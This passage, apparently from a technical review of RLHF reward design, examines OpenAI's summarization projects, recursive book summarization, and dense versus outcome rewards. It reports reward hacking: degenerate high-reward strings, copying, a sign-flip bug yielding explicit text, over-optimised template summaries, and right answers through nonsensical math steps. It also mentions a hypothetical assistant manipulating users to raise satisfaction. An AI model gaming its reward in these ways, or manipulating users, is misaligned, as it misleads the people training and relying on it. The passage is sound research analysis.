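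The 2020 project makes the second explanation less convincing for news. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers much more thoroughly, and the labelers still preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The openings were about 50 percent longer, which explained part of the gap, but after an adjustment for length they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which a labeler had rated the opening at least three points higher, and found the labelers' reasons sensible. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. Ten of the summaries included information that wasn't in the article.

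On Reddit, by contrast, simple extracts did poorly with the 2020 labelers. For a post by an 18-year-old unsure whether he was in a relationship, the first two sentences scored 1 out of 7 and the human summary scored 6. So the 2019 labelers seem to have applied a different standard to Reddit posts. But the comparison isn't exact, because the 2020 team removed very short and very long human summaries from its data, which would have excluded a summary like the one of the Emma Blackery post.

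A preference for copied text also doesn't prove carelessness. In 2020, when researchers compared pairs of summaries by a supervised model, they chose the one that overlapped more with the post 62 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for labelers. When a model often paraphrases badly, the summary that stays closer to the original wording is more likely to be accurate.

Accuracy is therefore probably a large part of why the copying model beat the other models, and the shortcut is a plausible reason why it beat people on Reddit. Neither project tested this directly. Researchers could do so by showing labelers a copied passage that misses the point of a post alongside a faithful paraphrase, and recording which one they choose.

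### The reference model as part of the task

The 2019 project also trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a particular style. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations for one task and the most vividly descriptive for the other. Five thousand choices were enough to train a model whose continuations labelers preferred to GPT-2's in 88 percent of comparisons for positivity and 86 percent for description.

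The instructions did not ask labelers to consider whether a continuation made sense or fit the story. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty for that, and called it "an important part of the task definition" in these experiments. The penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that had trained on novels and therefore wrote more or less coherent fiction. The formula for the optimal policy accounts for the labelers' idea of happiness through the reward r and for coherence through the reference model ρ.

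The team also trained a policy without the penalty, using a program that rated the positivity of text in place of human judgments. The policy learned to write strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the program rated 99.97 percent likely to be positive on average. These strings were a good solution to the problem as the reward alone defined it. For the experiments with human labels, the researchers adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance from the reference model, an average log ratio of 10 for positivity and 6 for description. In choosing these targets, they also decided how strange the text could become in exchange for being more positive or descriptive.

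The starting model had a similar effect in the summarization tasks. On Reddit, GPT-2 copied 4 percent of its sentences before feedback training and 71 percent after, while the supervised model went from 3 percent to 6 percent. On news, the supervised model copied twice as often as GPT-2 before training but less than a third as often after. So the initial copying rates alone can't explain the different outcomes.

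The KL penalty may be part of the reason. The penalty for copying a passage is larger when the reference model gives the whole passage a lower probability. GPT-2 had only learned to continue text, and may have given repetitions of earlier sentences a fairly high probability. A model trained to imitate human summaries may have given long copied passages a much lower probability, which would have made the penalty for them larger. Ziegler and colleagues did not test this, and another possibility is that each run gathered labels on different summaries.

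Whatever the mechanism, starting from the supervised model prevented most of the copying without changing the instructions or the pool of labelers. But only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. The labelers also liked these summaries less than those from the policy that copied more, so the policy that copied less did worse by the judgments it was trained on.

### A reversed sign

During the work on positive continuations, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text. If training maximises −R instead of R, the objective becomes

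−r(x, y) + β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

which pays the policy for moving away from ordinary language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, and the policy was in effect maximising

−r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The policy therefore learned to write fluent text that labelers would hate. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative and never to choose them, even if they were cheerful. Soon the policy wrote only such text, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to halt the production line.

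This accident is closer to a controlled experiment than most of what happened in either project, because apparently only the signs changed. It also illustrates the difference between fluency and purpose. The penalty kept the writing natural, as intended, while the reward determined its subject. Labelers had used a rule to exclude a rare kind of output, and when the sign was reversed, that rule described the best possible output. However, the researchers published no measurements of the faulty run, so their description is the only evidence.

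### A redefined task in 2020

For the second project, Stiennon and colleagues changed both the task and the way people judged it. They dropped news articles from the training data because copying an article's opening worked too well as a summary. They started with about three million Reddit posts and kept those from forums that a general reader could understand. For supervised training, they kept only posts whose human summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. Roughly two thirds of these were about relationships.

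In 2019, labelers read the text before the summaries, which makes it easy to check whether a summary's sentences appear in the source. In 2020, the researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. Labelers were in that position when they wrote down their first interpretations.

Labelers still faced difficult choices under the new definition. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 was about to go shopping for a wedding dress. She was afraid of bursting into tears in front of her future mother-in-law and was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly stated that she had doubts about trying dresses on. The other mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers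 preferred the first summary and three the second. The first summary would have broken the only explicit prohibition in the 2019 instructions.

OpenAI also managed the labelers differently. In 2019, as OpenAI later put it, labelers "often gave high ratings to summaries we thought were average". In 2020, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. During paid training, new labelers learned which summaries the researchers had preferred and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. It collected judgments in large batches and retrained the models between batches, instead of continuously sending labelers the policy's latest outputs. This left time to check the data.

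The 77 percent agreement between labelers and researchers isn't directly comparable with the 38 percent from 2019. Choosing between two summaries at random gives 50 percent agreement, and choosing among four gives 25. One way to compensate is to calculate how far agreement rose above chance, as a share of the largest possible rise:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

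Between labelers and researchers, this measure of agreement rises from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. Among researchers, it barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.46. So the second task was probably not much easier to agree on, and the improvement came from labelers moving closer to the researchers' standard. The comparison is rough because the summaries came from different models and the 2020 figures exclude cases where someone had no preference. Across all the 2020 training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73 percent of the time, which is 0.46 on the same measure.

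### What the 2020 models gained

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model reached about 70 percent. When labelers rated overall quality out of seven, 45 percent of its summaries received a seven, compared with 20 percent for a supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the human-written summaries.

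Labelers from the same workforce supplied the training data and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a model can do well on it by satisfying the labelers even when the labelers are wrong. The danger was smaller in 2020, when labelers in the evaluations behind these preference figures agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time, as often as they agreed with one another.

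The comparison with supervised training was uneven. The supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had quickly written for their own posts, while the feedback models also benefited from thousands of hours of paid judgment. It would have been fairer to pay labelers to spend a similar number of hours writing good summaries, then train a model to imitate those. Stiennon and colleagues decided that this would be too expensive, and they acknowledged that their supervised baseline was trained on less human data.

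It is also unclear how much of the gain required reinforcement learning. The team compared it with best-of-N selection from the supervised model's summaries. When the two methods reached the same average score, labelers found their summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from the supervised model. This suggests that much of the gain came from the reward model. Still, a policy that has learned to write good summaries takes much less compute to use than one that has to write hundreds and discard all but one.

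### How much of the gain was length

OpenAI reported that the labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the feedback models "converged to the longest allowable length". A longer summary can cover more of the post, so labelers could have preferred the models' summaries simply because they were longer.

The researchers adjusted for this statistically, which was possible because the human summaries in their data ranged from 24 to 48 tokens. After the adjustment, labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones 65 percent of the time, down from 70 percent. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

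Whether this third is a real improvement depends on what one wants from a summary. The labelers' guidance listed conciseness fifth among its six qualities and told them to give more weight to those near the top, so labelers who chose a fuller summary over a shorter one were following their instructions. Stiennon and colleagues described the balance between length and coverage as arbitrary, and their 48-token limit set in advance how far the models could lengthen summaries to cover more.

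The reward model, though, rewarded length more than the labelers did. In one test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. (A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 66.0 percent for the reward model.) When the edit made the summary longer, both rates were about 89 percent. The policy was therefore learning from scores that overstated the labelers' preference for length. Nobody measured how much of the final length came from that preference and how much from the reward model's additional bias.

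In other tests, the reward model was sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. It was less reliable with some crude artificial summaries, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice only 58 percent of the time.

### Optimising too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested how much the KL penalty mattered by training several policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different value of β. With a fairly strong penalty, the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. As β fell and the policies moved further from the supervised model, the predicted quality kept rising but labelers' preference for the summaries fell, until higher reward model scores were associated with summaries that people judged to be worse.

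The team published samples from a policy with an average log ratio of 250, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter model. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then described negative effects on his progress and ended with a plea for change. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive roommate followed almost the same template, with the same misspellings and, in several cases, a final "pls halp".

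These texts still contain the rough subject of each post, so the policy had found a way of writing that the reward model scored far too highly, rather than simply breaking down. The data may explain part of the pattern, because many of the Reddit posts ask for advice, and a good summary of such a post often ends with the question. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to human summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about two times in three. The over-optimised policy had trained against an earlier reward model of the same size, so a similar bias may have contributed to its pleas for help. The larger reward model preferred the original summary 75 percent of the time.

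At β = 0.05, a log ratio of 250 would have lowered the reward by 12.5 points, far more than the differences between ordinary summaries, so the final policies had little to gain from a ratio that high. But the researchers had to ask people to read the summaries to find the point where they began to get worse, because the reward model's scores did not show it. Over-optimisation also occurs with simpler scores. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

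### What changed between the projects

The two length rules set different limits and also took different forms. The 2019 summaries needed a line break near the end of the allowed length, while a 2020 summary ended whenever the policy produced the end-of-sequence token. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the later project with openly available models and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that did not produce this token within the length limit. Under such a rule, a short summary can still earn a good score.

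| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news articles, with a separate model for each | Reddit posts from selected forums |
| Starting point and reference model | GPT-2 in the main runs, a supervised model in a variant | A model trained to imitate human summaries |
| Data collection | Continuous, during training | Large batches between training runs |
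| Form of judgment | Best of four summaries | Better of two, with a degree of confidence |
| Labeler training | Short instructions and about 100 examples, with testing by Scale AI | Detailed instructions, paid training and regular feedback from the researchers |
| Order of reading | Post first | Summaries first, with a written interpretation |
| Length rule | Up to 75 tokens, with a line break required between tokens 55 and 75 | Fewer than 48 tokens, with no minimum for the policy |
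| β on Reddit posts | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Value function | Shared a network with the policy | Had its own network |

Even the results are hard to compare, because the two projects used different human summaries and different judges, who applied different standards. Labelers preferred the 2019 model to human summaries of Reddit posts 96 percent of the time, and the best 2020 model about 70 percent of the time, but the lower figure doesn't mean that the summaries got worse.

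The copying largely disappeared in the 2020 project. The researchers measured the share of neighbouring word pairs in a summary that also appeared in the post in the same order. It was 46 percent for the larger feedback model and 49 percent for the supervised model of the same size, so feedback training had not pushed that model towards copying. The smaller feedback model copied slightly more than its supervised counterpart, 53 percent against 49.

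The 2020 models might have avoided most of the copying even without better-trained labelers, because they too started from a supervised model. In 2019, that starting point had reduced copying on Reddit from 71 to 6 percent with labelers who had received no extra training. The lower length limit in 2020 also left less room for copying whole sentences. The evidence that better-trained labelers helped is stronger for overall quality, because agreement with the researchers rose so much, but the models were also larger and probably better at paraphrasing without introducing mistakes.

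Separating these causes would have meant repeating the 2019 project with one change at a time, and collecting new judgments for most of the repeats. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model alone took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. The results could also have been misleading, because the effects of the changes may depend on one another. For example, careful labelers might make a great difference to a model that is inclined to copy but very little to one that already writes in its own words.

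## Book summarization with each summary as its own episode

A novel is far too long for the method that OpenAI used on Reddit posts. The GPT-3 models available to it in 2021 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, and labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) therefore split each book into many small summarization tasks and chose to treat each task as its own episode. The wider aim, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), was to find ways to supervise AI systems on work that takes people too long to check.

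### From passages to a whole book

A program first cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter breaks or blank lines. The policy summarized each passage in up to 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, and the policy summarized that in up to 192 tokens. Further rounds combined up to eight summaries at a time, with a limit of 384 tokens, until a single summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages, 20 second-level summaries and a few summaries at higher levels. The same policy wrote the summaries at every level. Along with the text to summarize, it received as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit, which gave it context from earlier in the book but not from later.

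Training largely followed the 2020 recipe of human-written examples, comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Each human label concerned one summary, so Wu and colleagues also trained the policy on one summary at a time, and "no rewards propagate to other nodes of the tree". Labelers judged a summary only against the text that the policy had received. That text was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a series of model-written summaries at every higher level, whether or not those summaries were correct.

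This made supervision take much less labeler time. A labeler needed over 50 times as long to read and summarize a book as to do one of the small tasks. In the time spent on about 100,000 labels, labelers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

### A clue in chapter two

Suppose a passage early in a detective novel describes a furious argument about a will and mentions that the doctor went home by the garden gate. In the last chapter, the detail about the gate identifies the murderer. A labeler compares two summaries of the passage. One covers only the argument, and the other shortens the argument to include the gate. The labeler hasn't read the last chapter, and the guidelines discouraged small details, so the labeler probably prefers the first summary.

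If the passage summary omits the gate, the later summaries can't explain the ending. But those summaries are scored in other episodes, so their scores don't affect the advantages of the tokens in the passage summary. Keeping the gate therefore doesn't increase the low-level summarizer's reward and may reduce it, much as training favoured the worse outline in the earlier essay example. This is an inference from the set-up, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how often such details disappeared. Labelers might also recognise some clues, and the score for a passage would then include a guess about what matters later.

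To reward the clue reliably, training would need both an episode that includes the later summaries and a judge who knows what was in the book. If training added up the scores of all the summaries in a book, the passage summary could get credit for the ones above it, but the labeler who judges the next level sees only the passage summaries. If none of them mentions the gate, the omission would not lower the score at that level either. It might lower a score only near the end of the book, if the solution seemed to come from nowhere. The policy could even get a higher total score by leaving out complications that make the next summary harder to write.

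In an appendix, Wu and colleagues consider that kind of judge. Labelers would assess each summary against the full passage of the book it covers, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original where these were confusing or contradictory. The researchers found this appealing and thought it might reduce the build-up of errors, but they decided against it because their models could not process enough text at once, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' work harder.

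Later evidence suggests that access to the original helps. People now often use the same tree of summaries with models that have not been specially trained for it. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) warn that repeated merging can amplify invented facts. They tested Llama 3.1 models on court documents and recent books of more than 100,000 tokens. Giving the models source passages when they merged summaries generally improved automatic measures of accuracy and quality, and adding key sentences from the source to the summaries most often gave the best results. These experiments changed what the models read, but did not test changes to what training rewards.

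### What went wrong in the summaries

Wu and colleagues report that their book summaries often read more like a list of events than a coherent account. They suspected that some books can't be divided into independent parts. They mention mysteries, in which an early detail becomes important only later. They also describe love or resentment that builds slowly, where each sign is too minor for a chapter summary but the signs together form a major theme. These reports fit the garden gate example, but they don't show that the episode boundary caused the incoherence. Wu and colleagues thought that more reinforcement learning on the final summary might in theory make it more coherent, which would not require rewards to pass between levels.

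The best-known error came instead from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model summarized it as a proposal of marriage. A longer episode would not have supplied that context. At most, it might have encouraged more cautious wording. The guidelines already allowed this by asking for uncertainty to appear in square brackets, as in "[maybe]".

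Once a mistake like this enters the tree, judging each summary against its direct input discourages correcting it. Labelers would count a second-level summary as accurate if it repeated the marriage proposal and inaccurate if it corrected the mistake. The problem appears in a summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* that labelers rated 2 out of 7. A character named Mo dies in a crash in the first paragraph, but in the last she notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. In the human-written summary, the girl who dies is Finn, who watches over her family as a ghost. Confusion between characters was the first problem labelers raised.

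For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the models'. More than 5 percent of the summaries from the best model, with 175 billion parameters, received 6 out of 7, and more than 15 percent received 5. OpenAI describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary, so the model occasionally matched people but was usually well below them. Ratings for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than those for any of the separate tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. The summary at each step could therefore be judged adequate on its own even when the book summary was poor.

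The project also tested reinforcement learning against imitation of summaries written by paid labelers, a test that was missing in 2020. On passages from the openings of books, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. The comparisons also took labelers about a third as long to produce as the written summaries.

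### Judging a summary for its length

The 2020 summarizer had drifted towards the longest summaries it could write. To avoid a repeat, Wu and colleagues asked labelers, "how good is this summary, given that it is X words long?" When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, labelers were to imagine that each writer had a budget of exactly that length, and choose the summary that used its budget better. This kept the longer summary from winning merely because it had room for more facts.

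Length had an insignificant effect on quality in this project, and the summaries did not often reach the length limits. The researchers didn't train a comparable model on the ordinary question, so it isn't certain that the wording was responsible. A score that adjusts for length also can't determine how long a summary should be. The policy probably learned how long to make its summaries mostly from the human-written examples, which had suggested targets of roughly 100 to 200 tokens.

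### Which summaries to practise on

As the project went on, Wu and colleagues used three schemes for choosing the tasks in reinforcement learning:

- **First leaves:** the policy summarized the opening passages of a book in order, and each summary became context for the next.
- **First subtree:** the policy summarized the same opening passages and then combined its own summaries into one second-level summary.
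- **Full tree:** the program picked a level at random, and then a summary at that level. The policy wrote the summaries that fed into it, followed by the summary itself. The rest of the tree came from an earlier model.

Each summary remained a separate episode under all three schemes. The schemes differed in which tasks the policy practised on and whether it worked from its own recent summaries, but a later score never counted towards the reward for an earlier summary. Comparing them therefore can't show what effect a longer episode would have had.

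In the whole-book ratings, training on the first subtree did about as well as training on the full tree. Reinforcement learning on the openings of books, with only one round of combining, was enough for a model to summarize entire novels. This is less surprising because the tasks look so similar at every level. However, the last full-tree model with 175 billion parameters was noticeably worse than its predecessor, despite having more data, and the paper's other results come from the earlier model.

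Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline. They had done little tuning of the largest models because of the cost. Summaries also got worse higher up the tree, and labelers agreed less when judging from less coherent texts, so the training signal there was noisier. The choice of tasks may also have contributed. Only about a third of the full-tree training tasks were passage summaries, but these make up roughly nine in ten of the summaries in an actual book. Consistent with this, the best full-tree model was worse than the best first-subtree model at the lower levels and better at the higher ones. But the last model was worse at every level, which doesn't fit that explanation well. They could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

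### Letting later results reward earlier summaries

Wu and colleagues left open whether longer episodes would work better. With longer episodes, the policy would write more of the tree itself during training, so its inputs would be more like the ones it produces for itself in use. But each tree would need more computation, so the policy would train on fewer trees, and the reward model would have to score summaries less like those it had learned from.

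Their argument concerns which texts the models encounter. More recent projects have focused on how to assign credit to each summary, usually in a chain of summaries instead of a tree. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read scientific papers 500 tokens at a time while keeping a summary of at most 500 tokens. A second model then answered multiple-choice questions using only the last summary. As with the garden gate, a detail that one summary omits is lost to all later ones unless the paper repeats it. Training therefore gives earlier summaries discounted credit for later rewards.

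Jeong and colleagues also prove that picking the best summary at each step can fail. A summary that fills its space with details from the first part of a paper can earn the highest immediate score but leave too little room for the rest. In their test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a third of a point, and declining to answer earned 0, so random guessing would average zero. A model trained to imitate the best immediate choice scored 29 percent, slightly below the 31 percent of a model with no extra training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answers scored 54 percent. The difference can't all be due to considering later steps, because the 29 percent model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement.

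A reward that arrives only at the end is a weak guide to which summaries were good. In *Dynamic Long Context Reasoning over Compressed Memory via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every update to the memory earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. *InfoMem* (2026) notes that two attempts can therefore earn the same reward for a correct answer even if their memories differ greatly in quality. Jeong and colleagues added a reward at each step for how much the summary helped to predict the correct answers and how well it stuck to the text. This raised the score from 54 to 66 percent. On questions about details that appeared only in an early part of the paper, the score rose from 32 to 49 percent.

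An experiment with coding agents more cleanly isolates the effect of training the summaries. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), agents that run out of room for their history summarize it and continue from the summary. The reward depends only on whether the finished task is correct, and it applies to the summaries as well as to the rest of the work. In a comparison run, agents still wrote and used summaries, but training ignored the summaries' tokens. Summaries became shorter over that run, but became longer and more detailed when they were trained with the final reward.

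With trained summaries, the larger of two models solved 66.4 percent of a sample of software problems, compared with 64.5 percent without them, and 26.2 percent of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 21.7 percent. The smaller model improved from 54.5 to 56.0 percent on the software problems and from 12.4 to 20.2 percent on the command-line tasks. The software gains of 1.9 and 1.5 points are about as large as the variation between evaluation runs, which had standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.4 points. One would expect the change in length if details that help with later work had become worth keeping, although Li and colleagues studied coding, not books.

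Changing how summaries are scored can also preserve details without extending the episode. In *SUMONE* (2026), a model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of an agent's history from a summary. The summary's reward depends on how complete and accurate the reconstruction is, minus a penalty for length. A summarizer trained this way could be rewarded immediately for including the garden gate, but it would get the same reward even if the gate never mattered.

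## Experiments on which part of an answer is rewarded

Training can also give rewards within a single answer, after each token, sentence or reasoning step. Researchers call these rewards dense, and call a single score at the end sparse. They disagree about whether dense rewards only speed up learning or also change what a policy learns. In theory, the optimal policy stays the same if the extra rewards add up to the same total for every answer to a prompt, as in potential-based shaping. But many dense rewards don't meet that condition, and real training stops short of the optimum. Several of the experiments below used models that are weak by today's standards, so the differences between matched runs are more informative than the scores themselves.

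### The whole answer as one action

PPO usually assigns credit token by token, even though the answer is scored only at the end. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps by comparing PPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that treats the whole answer as one action and reinforces it according to its reward minus a running average of past rewards. The paper also tested RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a variant that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. If two answers earn 0.9 and 0.5, every token in the first gets an advantage of 0.4 and every token in the second gets −0.4.

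A fourth method, a plain policy gradient, makes the comparison more precise. Like PPO, it treats each token as an action and uses a learned prediction as its baseline. But it doesn't limit the size of updates, and it credits tokens with the reward that followed instead of relying partly on predictions.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. For each model and dataset, all four methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared the outputs with reference answers from the datasets.

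| Method | One action is | Wins, Reddit | Wins, dialogue (Pythia) | Wins, dialogue (Llama) | Average answer, dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 tokens |
| Plain policy gradient | A token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 tokens |
| REINFORCE | The answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 tokens |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | The answer | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 tokens |

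REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.1 points on Reddit, but the plain policy gradient, which works token by token like PPO, beat PPO by 2.8. On the Llama dialogues, the plain policy gradient accounts for 20.3 points of REINFORCE's 23.3-point lead over PPO. So it made little difference whether the action was a token or an answer. PPO's reliance on predicted rewards seems to have mattered more, since in separate PPO runs the reward fell steadily as the algorithm gave more weight to the value function's predictions. RLOO did better still, but it had the advantage of sampling four answers per prompt.

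All four methods were maximising the same total reward, yet PPO's dialogue answers averaged about a quarter of the length of RLOO's. The PPO run, which ended in 16-token answers and won 32 percent of comparisons, may have been badly tuned, so this isn't good evidence that token-level credit makes answers short. But it does show that two training runs with the same objective can produce models that behave very differently.

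### A reward for every token

None of those runs had any reward for individual tokens beyond the KL penalty. People rarely judge single tokens, so Zhong and colleagues derived token rewards from ordinary comparisons of whole answers. They relied on the result described earlier, that the log ratios of an optimal policy can serve as token rewards: multiplied by β and added up over an answer, they equal its total reward minus an amount that depends only on the prompt. The optimal policy is unknown, but DPO approximates it from the comparisons. Zhong and colleagues therefore used a DPO-trained model, π_DPO, in its place and gave each token the reward

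β₁ log[π_DPO(yₜ|sₜ) / ρ(yₜ|sₜ)] − β₂ log[π(yₜ|sₜ) / ρ(yₜ|sₜ)]

and added a conventional reward model's score at the final token, partly to keep answers from becoming extremely long or short. The second term is the usual KL penalty. With β₁ at 0.05, as in their main experiments, a token that the DPO model finds twice as likely as the reference model does earns 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035, before the penalty.

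They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and varied when it received the same rewards. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to varied requests, the length-corrected win rate was 27.0 percent with a reward at every token, 23.8 percent when each sentence's rewards came together at its end, and 21.1 percent when all the rewards came at the end of the answer. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the three versions scored 20.3, 19.0 and 13.1 percent after a correction for style.

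Without the length correction, the AlpacaEval gap between the first and last versions widens from 5.9 to 9.4 points. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the model with token rewards also wrote longer answers. On the Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the token-reward version to the delayed version in 67 of 100 comparisons. The ordinary PPO model in that experiment beat its supervised starting point only 41 percent of the time, so beating it is weak evidence of improvement.

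### Sentences and marked errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test of a sentence-level reward in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and graded the text with a public toxicity detector. One version received a single reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the complete text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence was added minus the toxicity of the text including it.

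Suppose the detector's score starts at 0, rises to 0.1 after the first sentence and to 0.7 after an insult in the second, and drops to 0.6 after the third. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and 0.1, which add up to −0.6, while the whole-text reward is 0.4. Without discounting, the two totals differ by the same constant for every continuation, so both versions have the same optimal policy.

Training with sentence rewards nevertheless reduced toxicity more than training with the whole-text reward. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. This average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger language model, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the whole-text reward but only to 9.77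 with sentence rewards. A plausible explanation is that a low score for a whole text also discourages its harmless sentences, while a sentence reward penalises only the insult.

Their second experiment changed the rewards themselves. A T5 model with initial training on 1,000 examples had to answer questions using supplied passages. Labelers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unsupported statements, and missing information. From these marks, the researchers trained three reward models:

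- **Relevance:** +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence.
- **Factuality:** +1 or −1 for each sentence.
- **Completeness:** a single score for the whole answer.

The total reward was a weighted sum of the three. For comparison, another model learned from the same labelers' choices between whole answers. Marking errors took the labelers about as long as choosing, roughly six minutes per question.

Evaluators compared the two models' answers to 200 questions. They judged the answers from the model with separate rewards more complete in 39 cases, less complete in 19, and tied in the rest. On overall quality, that model won 61 to 49, a margin that could easily be due to chance. The experiment changed the kind of label, the number of reward models and the placement of the rewards all at once, so it is unclear which change helped. The ordinary reward model was also a weak baseline, since it agreed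 with labelers' choices only 57 percent of the time.

Changing the weights was more informative because everything else stayed fixed. When Wu, Hu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46 percent longer. The share of sentences that passed the factuality model rose from 76 to 86 percent, while the share of phrases that passed the relevance model fell from 64 to about 42 percent. Removing a reward had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, answers were 76 percent longer than with all three rewards, and the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, the model answered briefly and directly but invented facts. Without the completeness reward, its answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information.

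The factuality reward may have encouraged copying because it accumulated with each sentence. About 82 percent of sentences passed the factuality model, and its weight was 0.5, so each additional sentence earned about 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.32 on average. Copied sentences were especially likely to pass. The toxicity rewards had no such effect because they measured changes in one score and could not accumulate.

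### Right answers from wrong steps

A model solving a math problem can be rewarded for its final answer alone (outcome feedback) or for each step of its work (process feedback). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two with a 70-billion-parameter model on school math problems from GSM8K. In the outcome version, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those that ended in the right number. In the simplest process version, it imitated complete solutions written by people.

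With a majority vote over 96 attempts, the two versions gave wrong answers to 23.5 and 22.3 percent of problems. Human raters then checked the reasoning behind correct answers and found at least one wrong step in 19.8 percent of the outcome model's solutions and 11.4 percent of the process model's. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough. Counting only mistakes that both raters found gives 7.9 and 4.8 percent, and counting those that either found gives 31.7 and 18.0 percent. The outcome model's rate is higher in each case.

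In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome model correctly calculated that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a day contains two days, multiplied six by two, and gave the right answer of 12.

A check of the final number gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer through nonsensical steps, and training then makes all of its tokens more likely, including the nonsense. The same check gives no credit to a solution that is sound except for a slip in the last subtraction. Outcome feedback therefore improves the reasoning only to the extent that bad steps lead to bad answers. In mathematics they usually do, but Uesato and colleagues expected this link to be weaker in other domains, where an undesirable step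 can improve the result. For example, an assistant might raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. They also cautioned that written steps don't necessarily reflect the network's internal reasoning, so process feedback may improve the explanation without making it faithful.

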